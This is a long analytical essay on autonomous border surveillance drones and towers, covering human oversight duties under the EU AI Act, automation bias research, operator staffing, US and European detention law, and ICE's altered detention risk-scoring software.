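People who want humans to make the decisions and people who want no border robots often oppose the same machines. Both would forbid software to fire a stun weapon at a migrant. Noor shares much of both views. He calls borders testing grounds and warns that the technology will spread, but he asks for a ban on fully autonomous weapons so that people keep control over force. A treaty that achieved this would satisfy the first group but not the second. It would still allow the drones that guide coastguards to boats, because those drones are unarmed and report to human officers.

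The two views can also give opposite answers. Suppose a rescue service's fully autonomous drone takes off when it detects a capsized boat and drops life jackets without anyone's approval. Molnar's objection to border enforcement gives her no reason to oppose it. Now suppose an officer flies a drone, follows a family for an hour and guides a patrol that deports them without hearing their asylum claim. Because people made every decision, supporters of human control have no complaint about automation, although many would object to the deportation itself. Those who oppose border robots altogether would also object to the drone, because it helped the patrol deport the family.

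Supporters of human control believe a good approval rule solves the problem, but critics fear that it makes the machines look acceptable and helps the agency buy more of them. Critics still use regulation when it is available. Protect Not Surveil lobbied for prohibitions within the AI Act and complained that the final text did not ban emotion recognition in migration control. In EDRi's *The EU AI Act fails migrants and people on the move*, Chris Jones of the monitoring group Statewatch urges campaigners to "mitigate the worst effects" of the new laws while working for a society with less surveillance.

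Achiume's two positions are in some tension. She would end the moratorium once governments had independent oversight, privacy laws and full transparency. But she also writes that without a fundamental shift away from racist and anti-migrant politics there can be "no redress" for the discrimination that digital borders cause. A government could therefore adopt every safeguard she lists, switch its towers back on and, by her own reasoning, still wrong the people they detect. Whether that is a reason to keep the towers off depends on whether a state can run a border fairly at all, and improving the software or having officers pay closer attention would not settle that question.

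## Can people supervise these machines?

Proposals to have officers decide on stops and force rely on those officers to notice when a machine is wrong and overrule it in time. The European Union has made such oversight a legal duty for many border systems. Whether someone at a console full of alerts can do it depends on attention and staffing. Psychologists have been measuring attention at such consoles since the Second World War.

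### What European law asks of a supervisor

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on systems classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The supervisor must also be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a button or something similar. A tower can simply switch off, but the designer of a drone that may hover at night over six people near a cliff has to decide in advance whether the safe state is to fly home or to stay there with the light on.

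Article 14 also requires the system's design to help supervisors remain aware of automation bias. It sets no limit on the number of alerts one person may handle and no minimum time for a veto. Oversight only has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under Article 26(2), the agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, argues that a stop procedure that needs consent from three levels of management would not be effective oversight. That seems right, but Article 14 doesn't state this.

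The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera that matches a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception removes only the second check, and the rest of Article 14 still applies.

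The two-person rule is fairly easy to meet even without the exception. Under the recital that explains it, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system's operator can be one of the two people, and an automatic log entry is a sufficient record of each check. The rule also does not apply to a tower that labels a shape as "person" without checking the person's identity.

Such a tower can still be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk border uses covers lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a person poses, tools that help examine asylum and visa applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page gives as examples surveillance towers and unmanned platforms that flag people so that a patrol can respond, and maritime systems that guide the interception of a boat, even on the high seas. A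 system that looks only for people in distress and reports only to rescue coordinators is not high-risk. Two identical drones could therefore be classified differently because of who receives their alerts.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The US Department of Homeland Security took the opposite approach, leaving a similar CBP system out of its rights-affecting category on the ground that an agent checks the output.

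None of these duties applies to border systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved the date to 2 December 2027. If a system is already in use when the duties start, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make it comply, unless they significantly change its design before then. A tower that enters service in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14. Some of the EU's large migration databases have until the end of 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

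The technical standards were not ready, which was one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Manufacturers therefore still lack an official standard for effective oversight.

### Trusting the machine too much

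Automation bias can lead people to miss events that a computer doesn't report and to follow its instructions when they are wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed both mistakes in a 1999 experiment in which students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction to act, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though correct gauges were in plain view.

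A tower can cause either mistake. If it wrongly labels someone "person with rifle", an agent could correct the label because she has the picture in front of her, just as the students could have read the gauges. But an override button doesn't help when the tower fails to report someone.

Knowing more about AI seems to help people supervise it, but the improvement isn't steady. In a survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They made a first choice, received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI tended to distrust the system. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off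 among those who knew a lot.

This result is worrying for an agency that plans to give its agents an afternoon's introduction to a new tower, since so brief a course might move them from distrust to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew and did not train anyone, so their study can't show what a course would do. Their participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no colleagues to consult and no responsibility for the outcome.

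Higher stakes do not reliably make people more independent of a machine's advice. In a 2024 experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a series of pictures, each shown for less than a second and marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, although participants did not know this. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

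The participants had only a faint memory to check the robot's assessment against, so deferring to it was not foolish. An agent with live video would be better able to check it. The experiment more closely resembles the situation of an agent who has glanced at a grainy thermal image for two seconds before the next alert arrives.

People with professional experience are vulnerable too. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 that about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from software, followed discriminatory software as readily as fair software. Their task differed from a border agent's because bias is a pattern across many decisions, and no single recommendation need look wrong. But an agent could also approve every alert with care and never notice that a tower mistook one group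 of people for armed smugglers slightly more often than another.

A human check can still be useful. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But when the people were better at the task than the software, the combination tended to beat both. A supervisor is therefore most useful when she knows something the software doesn't, such as that a local rancher checks his fences at dawn and carries a rifle for snakes. An agent supervising from a command centre three states away loses most of that advantage.

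### Watching for something rare

Attention also falls over time. During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators hunting submarines missed faint signals late in their watches. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist, had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. In results he published in 1948, they missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

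Autonomous towers spare agents most of this watching, but agents still have to look out for the software's mistakes, which are rare when the software is good.

People are bad at finding things that are seldom there. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If the same thing happens at a border console, a more accurate tower will produce fewer wrong labels, but its supervisor will catch a smaller share of them. The total number of uncaught mistakes would probably still fall, but the agency could not assume that the catch rate from an early trial, when the software made many mistakes, still held three years later.

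Agents' attention is most likely to lapse under periodic monitoring, which CBP told contractors it wanted. An agent who must accept or reject each alert has to at least look at it, but nothing prompts an agent who only checks now and then that the system is running properly.

Under EU aviation security law, airport staff should not normally examine a continuous flow of X-ray images for more than twenty minutes before spending at least ten minutes away from them. The AI Act has no comparable rule for staff at border consoles. Applying the same limit there would be expensive. Each person could review alerts for only forty minutes in every hour, so an agency would need 50% more people.

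### One agent and 120 alerts an hour

The load on a supervisor is easy to calculate. As an illustration, suppose that 20 towers each send 6 alerts an hour and that an agent needs 90 seconds to study the picture, check the map and decide what to do:

20 × 6 × 90 seconds = 10,800 seconds = 3 hours

Every hour brings three hours of work, so three operators could keep up only by working without pause.

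One agent can properly review 40 alerts an hour, while another 80 join a queue. After fifteen minutes, the queue holds 20 alerts, which is half an hour's work. If she takes them in order, each new alert then waits at least half an hour, which is how long the six walkers in the night crossing described earlier needed to reach the road. From then on, she would be opening alerts about people who had already driven away. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 640 alerts would be waiting.

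In practice, she might spend thirty seconds on each alert, or let the software rank the alerts and open only those at the top. Ranking is sensible, but it means the software's ranking determines which of its own outputs she checks. If the software wrongly labels something "animal" and puts it at the bottom of the list, she won't see the error.

The stage of control determines what happens to the other 80 alerts. If the drone needs her approval to launch, it stays on the ground. If it launches unless she cancels, it makes 80 flights an hour that nobody has considered, so two in three flights are fully autonomous.

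Three operators wouldn't be enough, because alerts arrive in bunches. In the night crossing, the agent had 140 seconds between the start of the countdown and the order from the loudspeaker, so a 90-second review has to begin within 50 seconds to finish in time. Call centres plan staffing with a formula by Agner Krarup Erlang, which gives the share of callers who will wait longer than a chosen time. The table applies it to the 120 alerts, assuming that they arrive at random and that review times vary around an average of 90 seconds.

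| Operators on duty | Share of time each is busy | Alerts that wait more than 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Nearly all, once a queue has formed |
| 3 | 100% | Nearly all, once a queue has formed |
| 4 | 75% | 29% |
| 5 | 60% | 8% |
| 6 | 50% | 2% |

A veto that works 98% of the time would need six operators on duty, twice as many as a simple calculation gives. Each would spend half the shift waiting, so a manager looking for savings would conclude that three of them were unnecessary. Staffing one position around the clock takes at least 4.2 employees on forty-hour weeks, before leave and illness, so six positions need at least 25 people.

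### How many robots can one person run?

Engineers ask a similar question about robots that need attention from time to time. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, of Brigham Young University, proposed a simple measure in 2003, which they called fan-out:

robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably by itself, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again. The number of robots one operator can run is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the robot the operator is attending to while the others run. If a drone can follow a group for six minutes before someone has to check on it, and each check takes 90 seconds, one agent can run 360 / 90 + 1 = 5 drones.

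The formula assumes that she turns to each drone the moment it needs her and immediately understands what it is doing. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, then at MIT, added waiting times to the model, including the time an operator takes to notice that a vehicle needs help. In their simulation, the number of drones one person could manage fell by up to 67%. Even when the drones acted unless the operator objected, an arrangement called management by exception that should be the easiest for her, capacity was 36% lower than the simple formula predicted. That would reduce the agent's five drones to about three.

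One person can supervise many more machines for some tasks. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues studied a US military exercise in which one person commanded more than a hundred drones and ground vehicles around a mock town. The commander's workload, measured by body sensors, often passed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.

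The commander could do this by giving orders to groups of robots and leaving them to work out their own routes, which makes neglect time very long. The exercise is good evidence that one border agent could send a swarm to search a valley, but not that she could judge what it found there. If twelve drones each find a group of walkers in the same ten minutes, she has to make decisions about twelve groups of people, and better navigation software will not make those decisions quicker. Agencies that quote a number of drones per operator should therefore say what the drones are doing, because one person might responsibly supervise fifty that are mapping a riverbed but only one that is telling a family to sit down.

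### Empty chairs on the northern border

CBP already has trouble staffing the posts that monitor its cameras and sensors along the Canadian border. GAO found that the specialists who do this work, who are not uniformed agents, filled 88 of 115 authorised posts (77%) at the end of fiscal 2024. The rate was 92% in the Spokane sector, in the west, and 57% in Swanton, which covers the border near Montreal. Officials in three sectors told GAO that their communications centres were short of staff and less able to monitor the equipment as a result.

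Between fiscal 2019 and 2024, the Border Patrol added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors on the US-Canada border, bringing the number of sensors to almost 5,000. Swanton, the sector with the most understaffed centre, received more of the new sensors than any other. Annual apprehensions there also rose from 1,563 to 19,773.

Even with 88 people covering every hour of the week and taking no leave, only about 21 would be on duty at once across eight sectors, or one for every 240 sensors. They also answer radio calls from agents in the field and write intelligence reports. One person may be able to monitor 240 sensors, since a sensor may send nothing for days, but on a busy night in Swanton few people would have been available to look at what the sensors sent.

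The position is hard to keep staffed because other local and federal employers pay more, background checks take so long that applicants find other work, and the job offers little chance of promotion. CBP created the position in 2018 with higher pay than the one it replaced, but the staffing rate did not improve. The senior official in charge of workforce planning told GAO that the Border Patrol had no plans to improve recruitment or retention and expected these specialists to leave for better careers.

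GAO recommended a plan to close the gap. The Department of Homeland Security agreed, and said that the Border Patrol was training other staff to fill the posts and would study retention payments. In *Northern Border Security*, GAO's June 2026 testimony to Congress, MacLeod (2026) reported that CBP had taken some steps but had not fully carried out the recommendation. Money is no longer the main obstacle. The 2025 law gave CBP $4.1 billion for hiring and training, and the 2026 law added $9.55 billion for Border Patrol agents and support staff. Both sums can pay for support staff, but the targets that CBP's commissioner gave Congress were for officers and agents, not for people to watch screens.

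These findings do not show how many crossings or mistakes went unnoticed, because GAO counted staff, not errors. They also mostly concern older equipment. Only three of the towers on the northern border were autonomous in 2024, and CBP could reasonably argue that the staff shortage justifies building more of them. That argument is weaker because the agency has not worked out who would review the alerts.

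### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules such as Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of software used by governments.

1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct the software's mistakes.
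2. Experiments and experience show that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore give little protection against flawed software.
4. They nevertheless make the software look safe, so governments adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to reject or repair.

A rule requiring human oversight can do harm if it helps a flawed system get approved. Suppose a border agency wants drones that order people to halt, and tests show that the software often mistakes hikers for smugglers. A legislature might refuse to pay for the drones, but if the rule lets the agency promise that an agent will check every order, the legislature may approve them. If the agent then catches few of the mistakes, hikers are worse off than they would have been without the rule, and the agency can blame the agent.

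Green's second premise has good support in the experiments on automation bias and rare errors. Douer and Meyer similarly point out that engineers often keep a person in the loop to handle unexpected events, which the person may be unable to do. Some systems also give even a careful supervisor little information. US immigration officials once altered a tool for scoring detainees so that it no longer recommended release, and an officer who relied on it would never have seen the case for releasing someone.

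*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, describes how a sound principle can weaken before it reaches the operator. Lawmakers require meaningful human control, an organisation turns this into checklists and logs, and the operator sees only a prompt she has to confirm. She remains formally responsible but may have lost any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. Longo is interpreting other people's research and did not observe operators, but the description fits the agent with 120 alerts an hour very well, because each click would create a record of human oversight whether or not the agent had a practical chance to disagree.

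The fourth premise is harder to prove, because it requires evidence that governments bought flawed systems because of an oversight rule and would have refused them without it. CBP bought hundreds of towers without any law like Article 14, which suggests that agencies don't need an oversight rule to justify a purchase. Removing the rule could also leave people with no check at all, and if the drones are going to fly anyway, a supervisor who catches one wrong order in five is better than none. Green's argument is strongest when the legislature can still reject a purchase.

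He proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that software is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its supervisors can do what the agency says they will do. The public could then review that evidence before the agency was allowed to use the system. Defenders of oversight reply that people could supervise much better under better conditions, and they have some evidence for this.

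Training is the most common suggestion. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. If they are right, telling agents to beware of automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, will achieve little. Practice with failures looks more promising than warnings. In an earlier experiment, Manzey and two colleagues gave some trainees an aid that made mistakes. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, but not enough to catch every error. A border agency could do the same by including incorrect labels in its exercises.

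A system can also make people think before they see its answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who received AI advice on choosing ingredients for healthier meals. Some had to make their own decision first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Under all three arrangements, people accepted wrong advice less often than when the advice was simply shown with an explanation. Participants liked these arrangements less, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from them.

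At a border console, the agent might see the thermal image without its label, type what she thinks it shows, and only then see the label "person with rifle". This should work well for serious decisions, but it takes time. If it adds thirty seconds to each review, the 120 alerts need four operators working without pause instead of three. An understaffed agency would have to use this procedure only for a few steps, such as an order to halt, and let agents handle routine alerts faster.

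Audits can show whether human supervision is working. The agency would record each time an agent overruled the machine, how long she had looked first, and whether she was right. The override rate alone is not enough to judge supervision, because an agent who rejects 1% of alerts may be supervising excellent software or approving almost everything without looking. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by sometimes inserting the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag and counting how often the screener notices.

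A border agency could plant wrong labels among the real alerts in the same way. If agents caught 45 out of 50 in a month, the agency could reasonably say that they supervise the software. If they caught five, it would have to reduce the number of alerts per agent or stop the drones from acting on the alerts. Agents would also see wrong labels more often, which should help them stay alert. This test would not reveal people a tower never reported, so the agency would also have to send staff past its towers at night and count how many set off an alert. Publishing both results before buying more machines would meet much of Green's demand for evidence, and Article 14 would not prevent it.

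## When does a robot detain someone?

People use the phrase "automated detention" for three things. A machine can physically block or hold a person, as when a ground robot parks across a track. A machine can raise an alert that leads officers to seize someone. After an arrest, software can recommend whether officials should keep the person in custody.

The legal question depends on what the machine does. When a machine blocks someone, a court has to decide when that person lost their liberty, since no officer touched them. When a machine alerts officers and they seize someone, the court asks whether they had a good enough reason. When software recommends custody, the person is already in a holding cell, and the question is whether the official who signs the form actually makes the decision.

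A drone that orders someone on foot to stop doesn't fit any of these neatly, because it doesn't touch the person and can't hold them if they ignore it. In the United States, whether it has detained them depends largely on whether they obey.

### Force or submission

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures of people as well as property. Police can seize someone by physical force, or by asserting their authority if the person submits to it. The Supreme Court set out this rule in California v. Hodari D. (1991). A teenager in Oakland ran from the police and threw away a piece of crack cocaine just before an officer tackled him. The Court held that the seizure began with the tackle, because until then he had not submitted and nobody had touched him. The police could therefore use the cocaine as evidence.

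In Brower v. County of Inyo (1989), police in California parked a lorry across a road behind a bend, and a man fleeing in a stolen car crashed into it and died. The Court called this a seizure because the lorry had stopped him as the police intended. If an empty police car had rolled downhill and pinned him by accident, they would not have seized him. Under this rule, an agency that sends a ground robot to block a track seizes a driver who has to stop for it, even if the nearest officer is forty miles away, but not if the robot has simply broken down there.

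Using force on someone can also count as a seizure when the person gets away. In Torres v. Madrid (2021), officers in New Mexico shot a woman twice as she drove off, and she kept driving until she reached another town. The Court held that the officers had seized her, if only for an instant, because they had applied force to her body in order to restrain her. A drone that hits a man with a stun weapon has likewise seized him, even if he staggers away. The majority declined to decide whether lasers, pepper spray or flash-bang grenades count as such force, so it is also open to argument whether a searchlight bright enough to blind someone does.

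### A walker under a searchlight

Suppose a man is walking north alone at two in the morning, two miles inside Arizona. A drone follows him for four minutes, then switches on its searchlight and plays a recorded order, in English and Spanish, to stop and sit down. The nearest agents are thirty minutes away.

While the drone only follows him, it has not detained him, and he may not know it is there. An ordinary searchlight probably changes little in law, since he can still walk on. But the order to sit asserts authority, and if he sits down because of it, the seizure begins then, half an hour before he meets an agent. The Supreme Court has not ruled on an order from a drone, but courts ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to leave, and few people would feel free to walk away from a police searchlight and a voice telling them to sit. Police in Tunisia have already used robots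 to enforce a pandemic curfew, according to Isaacs and colleagues.

If the man runs instead, then under Hodari D. the drone has not seized him, however long it chases him. The rule therefore protects a man who obeys but not one who stumbles through a canyon for an hour followed by a light, even though the man who runs is in far more danger. Some other rule, such as the agency's own pursuit policy, would have to cover the chase.

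If the man obeys, the thirty minutes create a legal problem for the agency. The Supreme Court sets no fixed time limit for a brief stop, but it expects officers to work diligently to confirm or dispel their suspicion. If a drone keeps him sitting on the ground and nobody asks him anything, nobody is investigating. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, distinguishes police robots that patrol with a human partner from those that patrol alone. The difference matters here because a partner on the spot can start asking questions at once. If the drone patrols alone, the agency would need an agent free to question him through its microphone.

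### Can a label supply suspicion?

Officers may stop anyone at an official crossing, but a roving patrol further inland needs a reason. In United States v. Brignoni-Ponce (1975), Border Patrol agents in California had stopped a car only because its three occupants looked Mexican. The Supreme Court held that agents on roving patrol need specific facts that reasonably suggest a vehicle is carrying people who are in the country illegally. They may consider the distance from the border, the usual traffic, recent crossings nearby and the driver's behaviour. Apparent ancestry can be one factor but is not enough alone. Federal regulations also require immigration officers to have reasonable suspicion before they briefly detain someone on foot.

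In the other leading case, United States v. Arvizu (2002), the first clue came from a sensor on a back road in Arizona. It detected a vehicle at about the time agents changed shifts, when smugglers might expect the road to be unguarded. An agent drove out and found a minivan. The driver slowed down and sat stiffly without looking at him, and the children in the back waved in an oddly mechanical way. The agent also learned that the van was registered to an address in an area known for smuggling. He stopped it and found more than a hundred pounds of marijuana. The Court held that judges should weigh such facts together, even if each has an innocent explanation.

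A tower's label can contribute to suspicion in the same way, but "person" alone adds very little, because being in the desert is not an offence. Any suspicion comes from the hour, the direction of travel and the lack of a road or house nearby, all of which software can report accurately. A thermal camera has a small advantage over the agents in *Brignoni-Ponce*, since it does not show anyone's ancestry.

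In Arvizu, an agent went to look before stopping anyone, and an agent who studies the drone's video and a map before she approves the order has done something similar. The harder problem is an order the software gives by itself, because then no officer has suspected this man of anything. The government could reply that officials supplied the suspicion in advance when they wrote the conditions, such as "anyone walking north here between midnight and four". That seems more like a checkpoint, where everyone has to stop, than like suspicion of one man. The Supreme Court allows immigration checkpoints without individual suspicion, but partly because they are fixed and visible and drivers can see that officers are stopping everyone. A drone that descends at night beside one walker has none of those features.

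A label such as "smuggler" would be a much stronger claim, and a court would need to know how often it was right. In Florida v. Harris (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has performed well in controlled tests and the defendant can challenge those tests. A court could treat software the same way, trusting a label with a good record on similar terrain and giving little weight to one whose error rate the agency kept secret.

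### Liberty under the European Convention

European judges would give less weight to the moment when the man sat down. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from being deprived of their liberty, which is more serious than a restriction on where they may go. The European Court of Human Rights treats the difference as one of degree and considers the type of measure, how long it lasts, its effects and how the authorities carry it out. Even a short stop can deprive someone of their liberty. In Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom (2010), police in London stopped two people for no more than half an hour to search them. The Court said the coercion pointed towards a deprivation of liberty, though it did not need to decide the question. Being kept on the ground by a drone for half an hour seems similar, and perhaps worse, because nobody is there to say how long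 it will last.

It is harder to say what counts as detention at a border. Ilias and Ahmed v. Hungary (2019) concerned two men from Bangladesh who spent 23 days in a fenced transit zone on the Serbian border while Hungary dealt with their asylum claims. The Court's Grand Chamber considered the men's own situation and choices, the legal rules and their purpose, the length of the stay, and how tightly Hungary had confined them. It found that they had not been deprived of their liberty, because they had entered the zone by choice, had stayed no longer than the asylum procedure needed, and could walk back to Serbia without danger to their lives, though they would have lost their claims in Hungary if they had. The Court did rule against Hungary for sending them to Serbia without properly examining the risks there. In 2021 it found that a family who spent nearly four months in the same zone had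 been deprived of their liberty.

A government that used drones at its border could fairly cite the 2019 ruling to argue that the walker was free to turn round, if the drone's message was "you may not enter". The argument would fail if the message was "sit down", because he couldn't then go in either direction and, unlike the two men, he had not chosen to enter a place where officials would hold him.

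If the stop deprives someone of liberty, Article 5 allows it only on a listed ground, such as preventing unauthorised entry. The state must also promptly tell the person why they are being detained in a language they understand, so a recording in two other languages would not be enough for someone who speaks only Pashto.

### How the walker could answer

A man stopped by a drone may want to say that he is afraid to go home or that he lives nearby, but he cannot reply through a loudspeaker.

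US immigration law lets anyone who is physically in the country apply for asylum, with some exceptions, wherever they entered. Recent presidents have tried to restrict this at the southern border, and courts have been deciding how far they may go. The right depends on being inside the country and asking an official for asylum. If the drone scares the walker back across the border before an agent arrives, he can no longer apply. In practice this would be a pushback, even if no official refused his claim or decided to send him back. Under EU law, an asylum application is made when a person tells a competent authority that they want protection, so shouting it at a drone probably does not count if nobody is listening.

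Someone with a right to be there has a similar difficulty. American citizens do not have to carry proof of citizenship, and a rancher looking for a lost calf may have none with him. Over a two-way link, he could give an agent his name and address, which the agent could check in a minute or two. Without such a link, which the Federation of American Scientists would allow, he cannot be released until agents arrive. The agency could also save recordings of these conversations, so that a lawyer could later prove that a migrant had asked for asylum.

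### A score for every detainee

Software has influenced custody decisions on a much larger scale than drones have influenced stops. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that runs immigration detention, introduced its Risk Classification Assessment across the country between November 2012 and January 2013. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) puts the number of people the assessment covered at 350,000 to 450,000 a year, including people whom the Border Patrol had arrested. DHS first told Evans and Koulish that it had no records of how the scoring worked. They got the rules and data on 1.4 million assessments only after suing.

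An ICE officer first asked about illness, pregnancy, children and other reasons detention might be especially harmful. The software then checked whether the law made detention compulsory. It added points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and points for the risk that the person would disappear, mostly from interview answers. It converted each total into a low, medium or high rating and combined the two ratings to produce one of four results: release, detain with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), detain without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. The officer could disagree, and a supervisor made the final decision in every case.

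Formally, there was a human in the loop, and at first supervisors often disagreed with the software. Evans and Koulish found that supervisors were overriding a quarter of its recommendations in February 2013. But most of their changes were towards stricter detention. The software recommended detention without bond for 47% of people and left the decision to the supervisor for another 20%. Supervisors ordered detention without bond for 76%, more than those two groups combined. Some local offices, for example, never offered bond to anyone with a drink-driving record, whatever their score.

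*The Human Factor*, by Robert Koulish and Ernesto Calvo, similarly found that local circumstances affected how officers used the scores. The project was meant to replace such local habits with a consistent measure of risk.

ICE responded to the overrides by changing the scoring. In January 2014 it raised the severity of drug possession and lowered the totals needed for a medium or high rating, so that one possession charge in the past five years ruled out a recommendation of release. ICE headquarters explained in a memo that the changes would bring the software closer to the decisions supervisors were already making, even though the supervisors were supposed to correct the software's mistakes. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had checked whether people it had rated low-risk went on to commit crimes or miss hearings.

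Later changes tied the scores less closely to risk. From February 2015, much of the flight rating depended on whether someone had entered the country after 1 January 2014, a date taken from the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. The Intercept (2020) reported that ICE also removed the option of bond that year. The software mistakenly treated a conviction for violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, though Congress had not made it so. Evans and Koulish think this may have wrongly denied thousands of people the chance of bond. Detainees, their lawyers and immigration judges did not see the scores, so nobody outside ICE could notice these problems.

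### The day "release" disappeared

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. DHS said this was to match President Trump's order to end "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE also made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

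The change happened on a single day, so David Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025) could compare decisions made just before and just after it. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%, a drop too sudden to be explained by a change in how dangerous the people ICE arrested were. Officers mostly kept following the recommendations, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone. Hausman cannot tell how much of the effect came from removing the word "release" and how much from changes ICE made to the flight scores at the same time.

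Hausman found that before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release someone but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Automation bias alone would not explain this, since it should have made them accept both. He suggests the reason may be that officers answer to supervisors and so lack independence. Judges who use similar scores for criminal bail do not answer to supervisors, and they often reject advice to detain. An officer may also expect more trouble for releasing someone who then disappears than for detaining someone without good reason.

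None of this shows that scoring must lead to more detention. Chugh (2022) argues that risk tools can improve due process for immigration detainees. A lawyer could, for instance, challenge a specific mistake in a written score, but not in an officer's hunch. But the lawyer has to see the score to do this, and ICE kept it secret.

### The New York lawsuit

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained ICE's data for the city through a freedom of information request. Before June 2017, ICE released about 47% of the people whom the software rated low-risk, and afterwards it released 3%, according to the NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. In February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued on behalf of everyone ICE's New York office arrested. The next month, a judge ordered ICE to assess each person individually. ICE then refused to stop using the altered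 software, according to the plaintiffs' account in the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*.

ICE settled in March 2022 and agreed to consider release in every covered case. The table uses the court's figures for the New York office, as Newsday reported them.

| Period | Released | Offered bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | About 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | About 0.1% |
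| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The last row covers the three years after ICE had promised to change, nearly all of them under President Biden. The figures also suggest that the software was only part of the cause. Hausman found that the national rate fell by half but New York's fell by more than nine-tenths, which points to a local policy as well. The periods in the table are much longer than Hausman's, so other things may have changed too, but an office that has decided to release almost nobody will probably keep detaining people whatever software it uses, if any.

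On 7 August 2025, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered the agency to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs, City Limits reported. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that the court extended its monitoring by one day for every day ICE fails to comply.

By then the government was adopting a policy that made individual assessment unnecessary for many detainees. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that until 2025, people who had entered illegally and lived in the country for years could get bond if they were not dangerous or likely to flee. The government then began holding them under a different law that does not allow bond, so the risk score no longer matters for them. The Sixth Circuit described cases in which officers had detained parents of American children without finding the parents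 dangerous or likely to flee.

The appeals court that covers New York rejected the policy on 28 April 2026. Its opinion called the policy potentially "the broadest mass-detention-without-bond mandate in our Nation's history" (quoted on MyAttorneyUSA, a law firm's website). On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the policy is lawful, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026). If the government wins, the New York settlement will probably protect far fewer people.

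### What counts as a human decision in the EU

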